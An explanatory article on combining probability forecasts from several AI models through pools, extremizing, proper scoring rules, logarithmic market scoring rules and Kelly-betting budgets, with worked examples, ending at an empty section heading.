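# Betting and market mechanisms for aggregating judgments from many AI models

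## Combining probability judgments: the basic concepts

Judgment aggregation combines several opinions on one question into a single opinion. It comes up in artificial intelligence when a developer asks several language models, or several copies of one model, the same question and gets different probabilities. The usual methods are averaging the answers, voting, or having the models debate. In betting and market mechanisms, each participant (a model, a copy, or a component of a larger system) instead stakes part of a budget on its opinion, and the stakes or the resulting price determine how much each opinion counts.

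Suppose three models put the probability that a new software release contains a serious security flaw at 40%, 50% and 90%, and the person deciding on the release needs one number. Neyman's (2024) doctoral thesis on forming beliefs under practical constraints, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a similar problem in which three equally trusted weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%, and the governor wants a single figure. In both cases, the sensible answer depends on why the models disagree.

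### Voting, median and pools

Four common rules each give a different result for the security flaw. The logarithmic pool works with odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | one yes (90%), one no (40%), one abstention (50%) | tie |
| Median | middle value of 40%, 50%, 90% | 50% |
| Linear pool | (40% + 50% + 90%) / 3 | 60% |
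| Logarithmic pool | odds of 2/3, 1 and 9, with a geometric mean of 1.82 | 64.5% |

A majority vote counts only whether each report is above or below 50%. It assumes that the voters are about equally reliable and that their degrees of confidence carry no information. A small change in one report can also reverse the result. If the middle model had answered 51%, "yes" would have won by two to one.

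The median stays at 50% even if the top report rises from 90% to 99%. Someone who uses the median assumes that an extreme report is more often a mistake than a sign of better information.

The linear pool is an average of the models' probabilities, weighted or unweighted. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of work on the subject, traces it to at least a 1961 paper by Stone. The unweighted average is exactly right if one of the three models describes the world correctly and each is equally likely to be that one.

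The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds. Log odds measure strength of evidence, because a Bayesian updates on new evidence by adding its strength to the log odds. The pool is therefore what a forecaster would believe if their evidence had the average strength of everyone's. Neyman compares it with the linear pool using the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither sees a monster. Each expert splits nearly all the probability between the two beds they have not checked. The linear pool puts 50% on the third bed, while the logarithmic pool puts about 95% there. The drawback is that one report of 0% forces the logarithmic pool to 0%, however confident the other participants are.

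Both pools accept unequal weights. Choosing the weights well is difficult, and a market leaves that choice to the participants' stakes.

### Extremizing

A combined forecast should add up the forecasters' separate evidence, which an average does not do. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so anyone who saw the flip should raise the odds that the coin is two-headed from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 2/3. If two forecasters each report 2/3 after watching the same flip, the right combined probability is still 2/3. If they watched different flips of the same coin, the odds double twice, to 4:1, and the right combined probability is 4/5. The reports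 are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both.

Extremizing is the usual correction for an average that is too cautious. It pushes the average away from 50%, towards the nearer of 0% and 100%. On the log-odds scale, this means multiplying the average by a factor greater than 1. For the three models, a factor of 3 is the same as multiplying their odds together, 2/3 × 1 × 9 = 6, which gives 86%. That is correct if every model started at 50% and the three pieces of evidence are independent given the true answer. A factor of 2 gives 77%, and Neyman cites earlier work in which that factor did well on real forecasts.

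More exactly, the push should be away from the prior, which is the probability everyone held before seeing any evidence. The 50% figure is only a stand-in for it. If 80% of releases contained such a flaw, for example, the reports of 40% and 50% would both reflect evidence against a flaw, and adding up three independent pieces of evidence would give 27% instead of 86%.

How far to extremize an average forecast depends on how much the participants' information overlaps. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average forecast of a team that works closely together needs little extremizing, while the average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot. Copies of one model that read the same documents look more like the close team, and their errors are also likely to be correlated.

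Random error is another reason to extremize, even when forecasters have the same information. A forecaster whose true estimate is 98% can report a number far below it but at most two points above it. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that such noise tends to pull the mean towards 50%, though not the median or, arguably, the mean of the log odds.

### Calibration, sharpness and accuracy

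A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events to which it gives 70% happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster that says 30% every morning is calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A forecaster also needs sharpness, which is the concentration of its forecasts near 0% and 100%. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, set forecasters the goal of being as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

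Averaging does not preserve calibration. In the example of the two coins, suppose each forecaster watches a separate flip. Both are calibrated, yet when their average is 2/3, the coin is two-headed 80% of the time, and when it is 1/3, because one of them saw tails, the coin is never two-headed. A theorem in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows more generally that a weighted average of differing calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and, on the whole, too close to the base rate. Roughly, evidence that only one forecaster in three has enters the average at a third of its strength. The average also tends to lack sharpness, a result from 2010 that *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) takes as a starting point.

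Language models are often uncalibrated to begin with, and on balance they err in the opposite direction, toward overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. When the task was to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated a 34% chance of success on average, but the true chance was below 10%. Averaging may help with such models, since *Forecast combinations* cites work showing that a linear pool can be better calibrated than its members when the members are overconfident. Extremizing that pool could undo this benefit.

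The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts N answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting bin b by the number of answers in it, n_b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

One forecaster can be more accurate than another and yet worse calibrated. Suppose model A answers ten yes-or-no questions with 60% confidence each time and gets six right. Model B answers them with 99% confidence each time and gets eight right. B is more accurate, but its ECE is 0.19 and A's is 0. This also happened in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which put 200 multiple-choice questions to fifteen models and one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Google's Gemini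 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right with an ECE of 0.086. The volunteer was less accurate, at 70.5%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.053.

ECE also has weaknesses. Its value depends on the number of bins. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that a model that expresses the same high confidence in every answer can get a deceptively low ECE if most of its answers happen to be right.

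### Proper scoring rules

Rewarding participants for a low ECE would be a mistake, since the forecaster who always says 30% would collect the full reward. A scoring rule instead assigns a payment or penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster maximizes its expected payment by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment. Some natural schemes are not proper. Neyman considers paying a weather forecaster the probability it gave to the weather that occurred. A forecaster who believes 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain earns 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54 on average by reporting honestly, but 0.70 by claiming to be certain of sun.

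Most applications use one of two strictly proper scoring rules. Let q be the reported probability, and let y be 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false.

Brier penalty: (q − y)²

Log score: ln q if the proposition is true, ln(1 − q) if it is false

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the quadratic rule to Brier in 1950 and the logarithmic one to Good in 1952. The first clear statement of the general concept came in 1956 from John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp. For the Brier penalty, the proof that honesty is optimal takes two lines. A forecaster who believes p and reports q expects a penalty of

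p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the squared term depends on the report, and it is zero exactly when q = p.

The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the log score falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. The two rules can therefore rank forecasters differently. Of the two models above, B has the better average Brier penalty (0.196 against 0.240), but A has the better average log score (−0.67 against −0.93) because B made two errors at 99% confidence. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can disagree about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data, so the rule has to fit the purpose.

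Voting also has a matching score, which gives one point for a forecast on the right side of 50% and zero otherwise. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that this zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper, because it does not distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the threshold. A participant that believes the probability is 51% can report 99% without lowering its expected score. Rewarding models only for correct votes therefore gives them no reason to state their confidence truthfully.

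### Prices as probabilities

A scoring rule can make each participant report honestly, but it doesn't combine their opinions into one probability, as a market does. Traders in the market buy and sell a contract that pays 1 if a proposition is true and 0 if it is false. A trader who thinks the proposition is 90% likely values the contract at 0.90, so at a price of 0.60 the trader expects to gain 0.30 by buying. A trader who thinks it is 40% likely expects to gain 0.20 by selling at the same price. Purchases raise the price and sales lower it until nobody wants to trade further, and one can then read the price as the group's probability for the proposition.

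Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objected that little theory supported interpreting market prices as probabilities. A reply, *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, gives conditions under which the price equals the traders' mean belief, and finds that in a broad class of models it is usually close to that mean. How close depends on the traders' risk aversion and the spread of their beliefs. A price under those conditions is close to a linear pool, so a market must do something more, such as give better participants more weight, to improve on a plain average.

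Human markets have a good but uneven record. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) cites figures showing that the Iowa Electronic Markets came closer to the results of US presidential elections than major opinion polls did in 451 of 591 comparisons. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) found that market forecasts were typically fairly accurate and better than most moderately sophisticated benchmarks. But market prices are not always well calibrated. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million sports trades on the US exchange Kalshi and found that prices matched frequencies in the middle of a contract's life but departed from them sharply as expiry approached. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) warns that pooling different subjects can hide large differences in how well calibrated prices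 are.

The idea that prices pool knowledge is much older than these exchanges. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place, and that prices carry the relevant part of it to the people who need it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economize, and few of them need to know why the price rose. Robin Hanson combined this idea with scoring rules. An ordinary betting market needs several people who want to bet on the same event, and many questions never attract them. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes market scoring rules, which work as an automated market maker when there are many traders and as a simple scoring rule when there are few. The logarithmic version, the LMSR, can therefore run with only a few participants.

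The case for having AI models stake budgets rests on two claims. The first is that staking produces better-calibrated collective beliefs than averaging or voting, because participants that lose when they are wrong have reason to bet heavily only on strong evidence, and those that keep losing have less left to bet. The second is that staking makes collective beliefs harder to manipulate. If the 90% model in the opening case reports 99% instead, the linear pool rises from 60% to 63% and the logarithmic pool from 64.5% to 80%, and the model loses nothing by exaggerating. If it had to stake part of its budget on the report, exaggerating would reduce its expected return, unless participants with beliefs as far apart as 40%, 50% and 90% found a way to profit by coordinating their reports.

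## Market scoring rules: how an automated market maker sets a price

When only three models are looking at a question, one that wants to bet may find nobody to take the other side. In the extreme case Hanson describes, one person has information and everyone else knows they have none. Nobody will bet against the informed person, so the price never reflects the information. Trade can fail even among several informed traders, because one side's winnings are the other side's losses, so a trader who cares only about money should treat an offer to bet as a sign that the other side knows something.

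A market maker removes both obstacles. It quotes a price at all times and trades with anyone, and whoever runs the market covers the market maker's losses, so informed traders can expect to profit as a group. This also suits language models, because a program can call them one at a time, show each the current price, ask for a probability, and work out the trade that moves the price to that probability. The market works even with a single model.

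### From log scores to a market

Hanson's market scoring rule keeps one current forecast, which any trader may replace. Let r_i be the probability that this forecast gives to outcome i. Under a log score multiplied by a constant b, the forecast earns b ln r_i if outcome i occurs. Each new trader collects the score of its own report and pays the score of the report it replaced, so its profit if outcome i occurs is

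b ln(new r_i) − b ln(old r_i) = b ln(new r_i / old r_i).

The trader cannot change the old report, so subtracting the old report's score doesn't affect which new report is best. Because the log score is proper, the trader maximizes its expected profit by reporting its true belief. It can also leave the forecast unchanged and make zero profit.

Suppose the three models from the opening case report probabilities of 40%, 50% and 90% for a security flaw, in that order. The forecast starts at 50%, and b is 100.

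| Change in the forecast | Profit if there is a flaw | Profit if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 40% | −22.3 | +18.2 |
| 40% to 50% | +22.3 | −18.2 |
| 50% to 90% | +58.8 | −160.9 |
| Total | +58.8 | −160.9 |

Adding up the traders' profits cancels every intermediate score, because one trader collects it and the next pays it. Only the scores of the opening and final forecasts remain. The market maker pays out 58.8 if there is a flaw and takes in 160.9 if there is none.

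The final forecast is 90% only because the 90% model traded last. In the opposite order, it would have been 40%. So the rule rewards honest reports but does not average them. The price combines opinions only if traders take the current price into account when they form their beliefs, or if limited budgets or caution stop them from moving the price all the way to their own estimates.

### Shares and the cost function

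The LMSR has an equivalent form in which the market maker sells shares, each a contract that pays 1 if a given outcome occurs. Let q_i be the number of shares in outcome i sold so far. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, give the cost function

C(q) = b ln(Σ e^(q_i/b)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. A trade that changes the totals from q to q′ costs C(q′) − C(q). The price of outcome i is the cost per share of a very small purchase, which is the derivative of C with respect to q_i:

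p_i = e^(q_i/b) / Σ e^(q_j/b).

These prices are always positive and always sum to 1. Taking the logarithm of the price formula gives b ln p_i = q_i − C(q). A trader's profit in outcome i is the number of shares it bought in i minus what it paid, so

(q′_i − q_i) − (C(q′) − C(q)) = b ln(p′_i / p_i).

This is the same profit as in the chain of log scores.

Now take a yes-or-no question with b = 100 and no shares sold, so that each side costs 0.5. A model that believes the probability of yes is 0.8 buys yes shares until their price reaches 0.8. That happens when e^(q/100) = 4, after 100 ln 4 = 138.6 shares. The purchase costs 100 ln(4 + 1) − 100 ln(1 + 1) = 91.6, an average of 0.66 per share. If the answer is yes, the shares pay 138.6 and the model gains 47.0. If the answer is no, it loses the 91.6. By its own belief it expects

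0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6 = 19.3.

This expected profit equals b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_i ln(p_i / r_i), which measures how far the trader's belief p is from the old price r. The divergence is 0.193 here, and it would be zero if the trader agreed with the price.

The model's expected profit is highest if it stops buying when the price reaches 0.80. Below that price, each share costs less than the 0.80 the model thinks it is worth, and above it, each share costs more. The model expects a profit of 16.7 if it stops at 0.70 and 14.8 if it continues to 0.90. If it exaggerates its belief and pushes the price to 0.99, it expects to lose 23.6. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) note in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that honest reporting is a dominant strategy for a trader that treats each trade as its last and is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about expected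 profit. Traders who plan several trades ahead can have reasons to hold back or mislead.

The cost is also path independent, meaning it depends only on where the price starts and ends. Moving the price from 50% to 70% costs 51.1 and moving it from 70% to 80% costs another 40.5, for the same total of 91.6 as moving it directly from 50% to 80%. A trader therefore gains nothing by splitting an order, and a trader that buys shares and sells them back before anyone else trades breaks even.

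### The market maker's loss and the choice of b

If outcome i occurs, the market maker loses b ln(final price of i / opening price of i). Because no final price exceeds 1, the loss with n outcomes that all start at 1/n is at most b ln n, or 69.3 in the worked example, however many traders take part and however often they trade. *LOPMM* (2026) shows that the market maker's average loss, with each outcome weighted by its closing price, is b times the divergence of the closing prices from the opening prices, so the operator in effect pays for how much the traders change its forecast.

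An operator who has an opinion should open the market at that opinion. The operator's highest possible expected loss is then b times the entropy of the opening prices, −Σ r_i ln r_i. With b = 100, this is 32.5 for a market that opens at 90%, compared with 69.3 for one that opens at 50%. The worst-case loss is larger, though. If the outcome priced at 10% occurs and the traders were certain it would, the operator loses 230.

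The liquidity parameter b determines both the size of this subsidy and how easily traders can move the price. The table shows the effect of b on a yes-or-no market that opens at 50%, with a trader whose probability estimate is 80%.

| b | Market maker's largest loss | Amount at risk in moving the price to 80% | Price the trader reaches with a budget of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 80% |
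| 100 | 69.3 | 91.6 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 693 | 916 | 51% |

If b is too small, a participant with a small budget can push the price anywhere, and if b is too large, the price hardly moves from its opening value. Multiplying b and every budget by the same factor leaves prices unchanged, so only the ratio between them matters. An operator that rewards AI models in points can provide any subsidy, but it still has to decide how far a typical budget should move the price.

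Theory offers little help in setting the liquidity, which Devanur, Dudík and colleagues (2015) call "more (black) art than science" in *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets*. No alternative design avoids the trade-off either. According to *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012), some market makers with a given maximum loss are more liquid near even odds and others near extreme prices, but none is more liquid than the others at every price. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) applies learning algorithms to the problem, using a set of candidate cost functions.

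### Limited budgets and cautious traders

A trader with budget B can make only those trades on which it could never lose more than B. On a yes-or-no question, this means that it can raise the price from r to at most

1 − (1 − r) e^(−B/b).

With b = 100, a trader with a budget of 20 raises the price from 50% to 59.1%. A second trader with the same belief and budget raises it to 66.5%, the same price one trader with 40 would have reached. Devanur and colleagues call this property budget additivity. They prove that the LMSR has it, even in a market with several independent questions, and that the quadratic market scoring rule, which uses the Brier score instead of the log score, does not. Under the LMSR, dividing one AI model's budget among ten copies with the same belief therefore gives them no more influence than the original had, whereas in a plain average each copy would count as a full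 vote.

Budgets can also make the order of trading matter less. Suppose the three models have 25 each and keep trading in turn until each has either moved the price to its own forecast or run out of money. The price settles at 50%, whether the 40% model or the 90% model goes first. By then both of these models have used up their budgets, and the middle one still has money to set the price. The result matches the median of the three forecasts, not either of the pools. Devanur and colleagues warn that budget limits can cause jumps and odd results, and cite work questioning whether the resulting prices aggregate anything useful.

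Risk aversion limits trading more smoothly. Suppose a trader starts with 100, believes an event has an 80% chance, and maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth, which makes it avoid large losses. It could afford to move the price from 50% to 80%, but it stops at about 66%. Devanur and colleagues explain that when risk aversion is the only limit on trading, one can interpret the price as a weighted average of the traders' beliefs, and for traders like this one the weights are their shares of the total wealth.

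With three or more outcomes, a limited budget can push a price away from a trader's belief. Suppose a release has no flaw, a minor flaw or a serious one, with each outcome priced at 33.3%, and a model believes the probabilities are 60%, 34% and 6%. If b is 100 and the model can lose at most 10.5, its best trade moves the prices to 40%, 30% and 30%. The price of a minor flaw falls even though the model thought it was slightly too low. This happens because the model earns most by putting its whole budget on the outcome it finds most underpriced, and raising that price lowers the other two. Fortnow and Sami (2012), in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, prove that, under reasonable conditions, no market scoring rule always moves prices directly towards such a trader's belief. They also present a modified rule that does. An operator who infers a model's beliefs from price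 movements could therefore be misled, and would do better to ask the model for its full forecast.

The distortion may matter less over many trades. In simulations with a different market maker, *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025) found that traders with limited budgets, trading one after another, still moved the price to their belief at a rate proportional to their budgets.

A budget also limits the harm from a badly informed participant. In the LMSR, a trader that can lose at most B can lower the log score of the market's forecast by at most B/b. With B = 20 and b = 100, that limit is 0.2. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014) proves a similar limit for a broader class of markets.

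### Other market makers

The LMSR belongs to a large family. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, start from five conditions that a reasonable market maker should meet:

- The cost of a bundle of shares doesn't depend on how a trader splits the purchase.
- Every security has a well-defined price at every moment.
- Buying a bundle never lowers its price.
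- No trade guarantees a profit whatever the outcome, a gain known as arbitrage.
- Traders can move the prices to match any belief.

Path independence alone implies that some cost function C sets the prices. The other conditions force C to be convex, and they force the possible prices to be exactly the averages that one can form from the securities' payoffs. When there is one security per outcome, these are simply all the probability distributions. Abernethy and colleagues then show how to build such a cost function from a strictly convex function R:

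C(q) = maximum over prices x of (Σ x_i q_i − R(x)).

The current price is the x that achieves the maximum. The market maker can lose no more than the highest value of R at any outcome's payoffs minus the lowest value of R at any price.

For the LMSR, R(x) = b Σ x_i ln x_i. This is 0 when one outcome has probability 1 and −b ln n when all are equally likely, so the market maker's largest loss is b ln n. Replacing R with b Σ x_i² gives the quadratic market scoring rule, whose largest loss is b(n − 1)/n. This stays below b for any number of outcomes, so the LMSR must be popular for other advantages, such as budget additivity and its treatment of conditional bets.

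The trade-off between subsidy and liquidity applies to every market maker in this family. In a deeper market, a trade of a given size moves prices less, and the gap between the buying and selling price of a fixed bundle is narrower. A trader whose belief lies inside that gap has no reason to trade, so a narrower gap lets the price reflect more precise beliefs. But Abernethy and colleagues prove that the market maker's worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to the depth.

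### The link to online learning

Chen and Vaughan show that these market makers are mathematically equivalent to a class of learning algorithms. In learning from expert advice, an algorithm assigns N experts weights that sum to 1. In each round, every expert incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and the algorithm incurs the weighted average of these losses. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the expert with the lowest total loss. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round approaches zero as T grows. Weighted Majority, a standard example, gives each expert a weight proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is the expert's total loss so far and η is the learning rate.

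This is the LMSR price formula with −ηL in place of q/b. To turn a market maker into a learning algorithm, one treats each expert as an outcome and sells ε shares in it for every unit of loss it suffers, where ε is a small number. The prices then serve as the weights. The limit on the market maker's loss translates into a limit on regret. If the market maker can never lose more than M, and φ bounds how fast its prices respond to trades, the regret is at most

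M/ε + εφT/2.

The first term is the market maker's maximum loss, and the second comes from price changes within each trade. For the LMSR, M = b ln N and φ = 2/b. With the best choice of ε, b cancels and the regret is at most 2√(T ln N), the standard guarantee for Weighted Majority. With three experts and 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 66, or less than 0.07 per round. The function R corresponds to the regularizer, the term that keeps a learning algorithm from changing its weights too abruptly. With the quadratic R, the algorithm is online gradient descent.

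The experts in this equivalence correspond to outcomes, not traders, so it doesn't show that a market learns which participants to trust. The market maker learns a probability distribution from trades much as an algorithm learns from training data. Chen and Vaughan think this hints at why market prices are often accurate. But the guarantee holds for any sequence of trades, including foolish ones, so it doesn't imply that prices are accurate unless the trades themselves carry information.

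### Markets over linked propositions

Prices in separate markets can be inconsistent. Suppose shares in "the release has a serious flaw" trade at 0.40 in one market, and shares in "attackers exploit a serious flaw in the release" trade at 0.50 in another. The second proposition implies the first, so anyone can buy the first and sell the second for a certain gain of at least 0.10 per pair of shares. The group's probabilities remain inconsistent until someone does so. Racetrack betting has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues point out that a bet on a horse to win has no direct effect on the odds that it will finish in the top two.

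A combinatorial market instead keeps a single distribution over all combinations of truth values and derives every price from it. The prices are therefore consistent, and a trade on one proposition immediately changes the prices of the propositions linked to it. Ten yes-or-no propositions have 1,024 combinations, so the maximum subsidy is b ln 1,024 = 693 for b = 100, the same as for ten separate markets. Hanson proves more generally that, for a given b, covering all the combinations never raises the operator's maximum expected cost.

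Participants can also bet on conditional probabilities. Suppose the market gives 50% to no flaw, 25% to a flaw that attackers exploit and 25% to a flaw that they don't. A model that specializes in attacks estimates that a flaw, if there is one, has an 80% chance of being exploited, rather than the market's 50%. It moves the last two probabilities to 40% and 10%. If there is no flaw, the bet is void. If there is one, the model gains 47.0 or loses 91.6, as in the worked trade. The probability of a flaw stays at 50%, so the bet doesn't affect a question for which the model has no estimate. Hanson proves that when there are at least three possible outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only one under which a conditional bet always leaves the probability of the condition unchanged.

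The prices are hard to compute. The LMSR formula sums over every combination of outcomes, and fifty propositions have about 10^15 combinations. Chen and colleagues proved that pricing is #P-hard even if traders can bet only on statements of the form "X or Y". This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for that, so a general shortcut for pricing is unlikely.

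Their proof uses the market to count the solutions of a logical formula. The formula has N propositions, k clauses of the form "X or Y", and at least one solution. A trader buys b ln 2^N shares in each clause. In the sum inside the cost function, each combination of truth values that satisfies all k clauses then contributes 2^(kN). Every other combination contributes at most 2^((k−1)N), and together these contribute less than a single solution does. Dividing the sum by 2^(kN) and rounding down therefore gives the number of solutions, so a fast method for computing the cost function would also count them quickly. Bets on rankings, such as "A beats B", are equally hard to price. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the result from the LMSR to a wider class of market makers.

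These results concern the worst case, and some structures are easy to price. Efficient methods exist for certain bets on knockout tournaments and for bets that a number falls within an interval. For interval bets, *Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities* (2024) shows that the best known methods are already as fast as possible. An operator can also calculate prices directly in a small market. Hanson put the practical limit at about a dozen variables with a few values each.

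The operator could approximate prices instead, but a trader that finds a pattern in the errors can bet against them repeatedly and drain the operator's money. Hanson suggests running several smaller market makers, each of which computes exact prices for its own group of propositions. Traders can profit from differences between their prices, but only up to the total subsidy. Abernethy and colleagues deliberately allow somewhat inconsistent prices in a market for bets such as "A beats B". Traders can sometimes make a guaranteed profit, but other traders pay for it, and the limit on the market maker's loss stays the same. Prices in both designs can be inconsistent for a time, so they lose part of the intended benefit of a combinatorial market.

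Another option is to record only the direct dependencies between propositions, in a Bayes net. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes two such markets with human traders. DAGGRE covered foreign events and ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 claims at a time and 300 users a month. SciCast, which covered science and technology, was planned for about 1,000 claims and 3,000 users a month.

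## Budgets: how past accuracy becomes influence

A model's budget limits how far it can move the price on any one question. Winning bets increase the budget and losing bets shrink it, so over a series of questions, the models that have forecast best gain the most influence. How quickly this happens depends on how much of its budget each model stakes.

### Kelly betting

A bettor that maximizes expected profit stakes everything whenever the price looks favourable, so a single loss ruins it. A Kelly bettor instead chooses the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) states that a Kelly bettor becomes richer, with probability 1, than an otherwise identical bettor that follows another rule, over a long enough series of bets.

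Let m be the price of a yes contract on some event, so that a no contract costs 1 − m. Suppose a bettor spends a share x of its wealth on yes and the rest on no. This covers every possible bet, because holding one of each contract is the same as holding 1 in cash. The bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by x/m if the event happens and by (1 − x)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. For a bettor that believes the probability is p, the expected logarithm of this multiplier is

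p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x) − p ln m − (1 − p) ln(1 − m).

Only the first two terms depend on x, and their sum is the expected log score of a forecaster that believes p and reports x. Because the log score is proper, the best choice is x = p. A Kelly bettor therefore divides its wealth between the outcomes in proportion to its beliefs, whatever the price.

The price determines how much of that wealth is at risk. A model that believes 0.9 when the price is 0.6 spends 90% of its wealth on yes and 10% on no. After matching yes and no pairs cancel, 75% of its wealth is at risk on yes. In general, for a belief p and price m, the fraction at risk is (p − m)/(1 − m) if p is above m and (m − p)/m if it is below.

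### The price as a weighted average

Beygelzimer and colleagues consider a market without a subsidy, in which an auctioneer finds the price that balances purchases and sales. Let w_i be model i's share of the total wealth, so that the shares sum to 1. Together, the models spend Σ w_i p_i on yes and receive (Σ w_i p_i)/m yes contracts. If the event happens, these contracts must pay out exactly the money in the market, which is 1. The price is therefore the wealth-weighted average of the beliefs:

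m = Σ w_i p_i.

Settlement multiplies each model's wealth by the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, divided by the price of that outcome. The table shows this for three models that start with equal wealth and assign an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

| Belief | Wealth at risk | Share of wealth before | Share if the event happens | Share if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
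| 0.9 | 75%, on yes | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| 0.6 | none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | 50%, on no | 1/3 | 1/6 | 7/12 |
| Price if the models keep their beliefs | | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The first price equals an unweighted linear pool, a known result that *Condorcet Markets* (2023) restates. Budgets affect the price only from the second question on.

The derivation assumes that each model ignores its own effect on the price. This is reasonable with hundreds of traders but not with three. If the 0.9 model accounts for its effect and the other two report honestly, it does best by betting as if its probability were about 0.84.

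### Budgets as Bayesian weights

The wealth update is Bayes' rule. If one treats w_i as the prior probability that model i is the right one, its posterior probability after the event happens is w_i p_i / Σ w_j p_j, which is also the model's new share of the wealth. After many questions, in any order, each model's wealth is proportional to its starting wealth times the product of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes.

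Beygelzimer and colleagues illustrated this with 100 simulated Kelly bettors, each with a fixed, random belief between 0 and 1. The bettors bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. After the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the distribution of wealth across beliefs almost exactly matched the posterior of a Bayesian who had started with no opinion and seen the same 15 results. Over 150 rounds, shifts in wealth alone made the price closely follow the observed frequency.

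The update also guarantees that the market keeps up with its best member. Let L be the market's total log loss, meaning its total log score with the sign reversed, and let L_i be model i's. By the end of the series, model i's wealth has grown from w_i to w_i e^(L − L_i). No model can own more than all the money, so this is at most 1, and therefore

L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i).

If N models start with equal budgets, the market's total log loss exceeds the best model's by at most ln N. For three models, that limit is 1.10 over the whole series, however many questions there are and even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. By contrast, the bound on excess loss for Weighted Majority with general losses grows with the square root of the number of questions.

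The same formula shows what the market cannot do. The final shares of wealth sum to 1, so

e^(−L) = Σ w_i e^(−L_i).

The left side is a weighted average of the models' values of e^(−L_i), so it can't exceed the largest of them. So a market of full Kelly bettors never has a lower total log loss than its best member. It also gives the same probabilities as an operator who collects the models' forecasts and weights them by Bayes' rule. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) finds a similar equivalence for a wagering mechanism in which honest participants reinvest their winnings. To improve on the Bayesian average, a market has to get better reports from the models, or let them stake more on some questions than on others.

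A plain average can beat each of its members. Suppose one model specializes in software and another in law. Each gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in its own field and 0.5 in the other. On one question from each field, the plain average gives the correct answer 0.7 both times, for a product of 0.49. Either model alone has a product of 0.45. If the software question comes first, the Kelly market also gives its correct answer 0.7, but then moves money to the software model. This lowers the market's probability for the correct answer to the law question to 0.643, so its product is 0.45, the same as either model alone.

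*Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, Millin and Geras, 2012) explains why this happens. Bayesian averaging suits cases where one participant is right and the market only has to identify which one, but the best forecast is often a lasting mixture of several participants' forecasts. The paper therefore also considers a batch update, in which each participant divides its wealth equally among all the training questions and the market settles them together. Repeating this update yields the usual estimates of the best mixing weights. In the example of the two specialists, each specialist keeps half the wealth.

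### Other ways of betting

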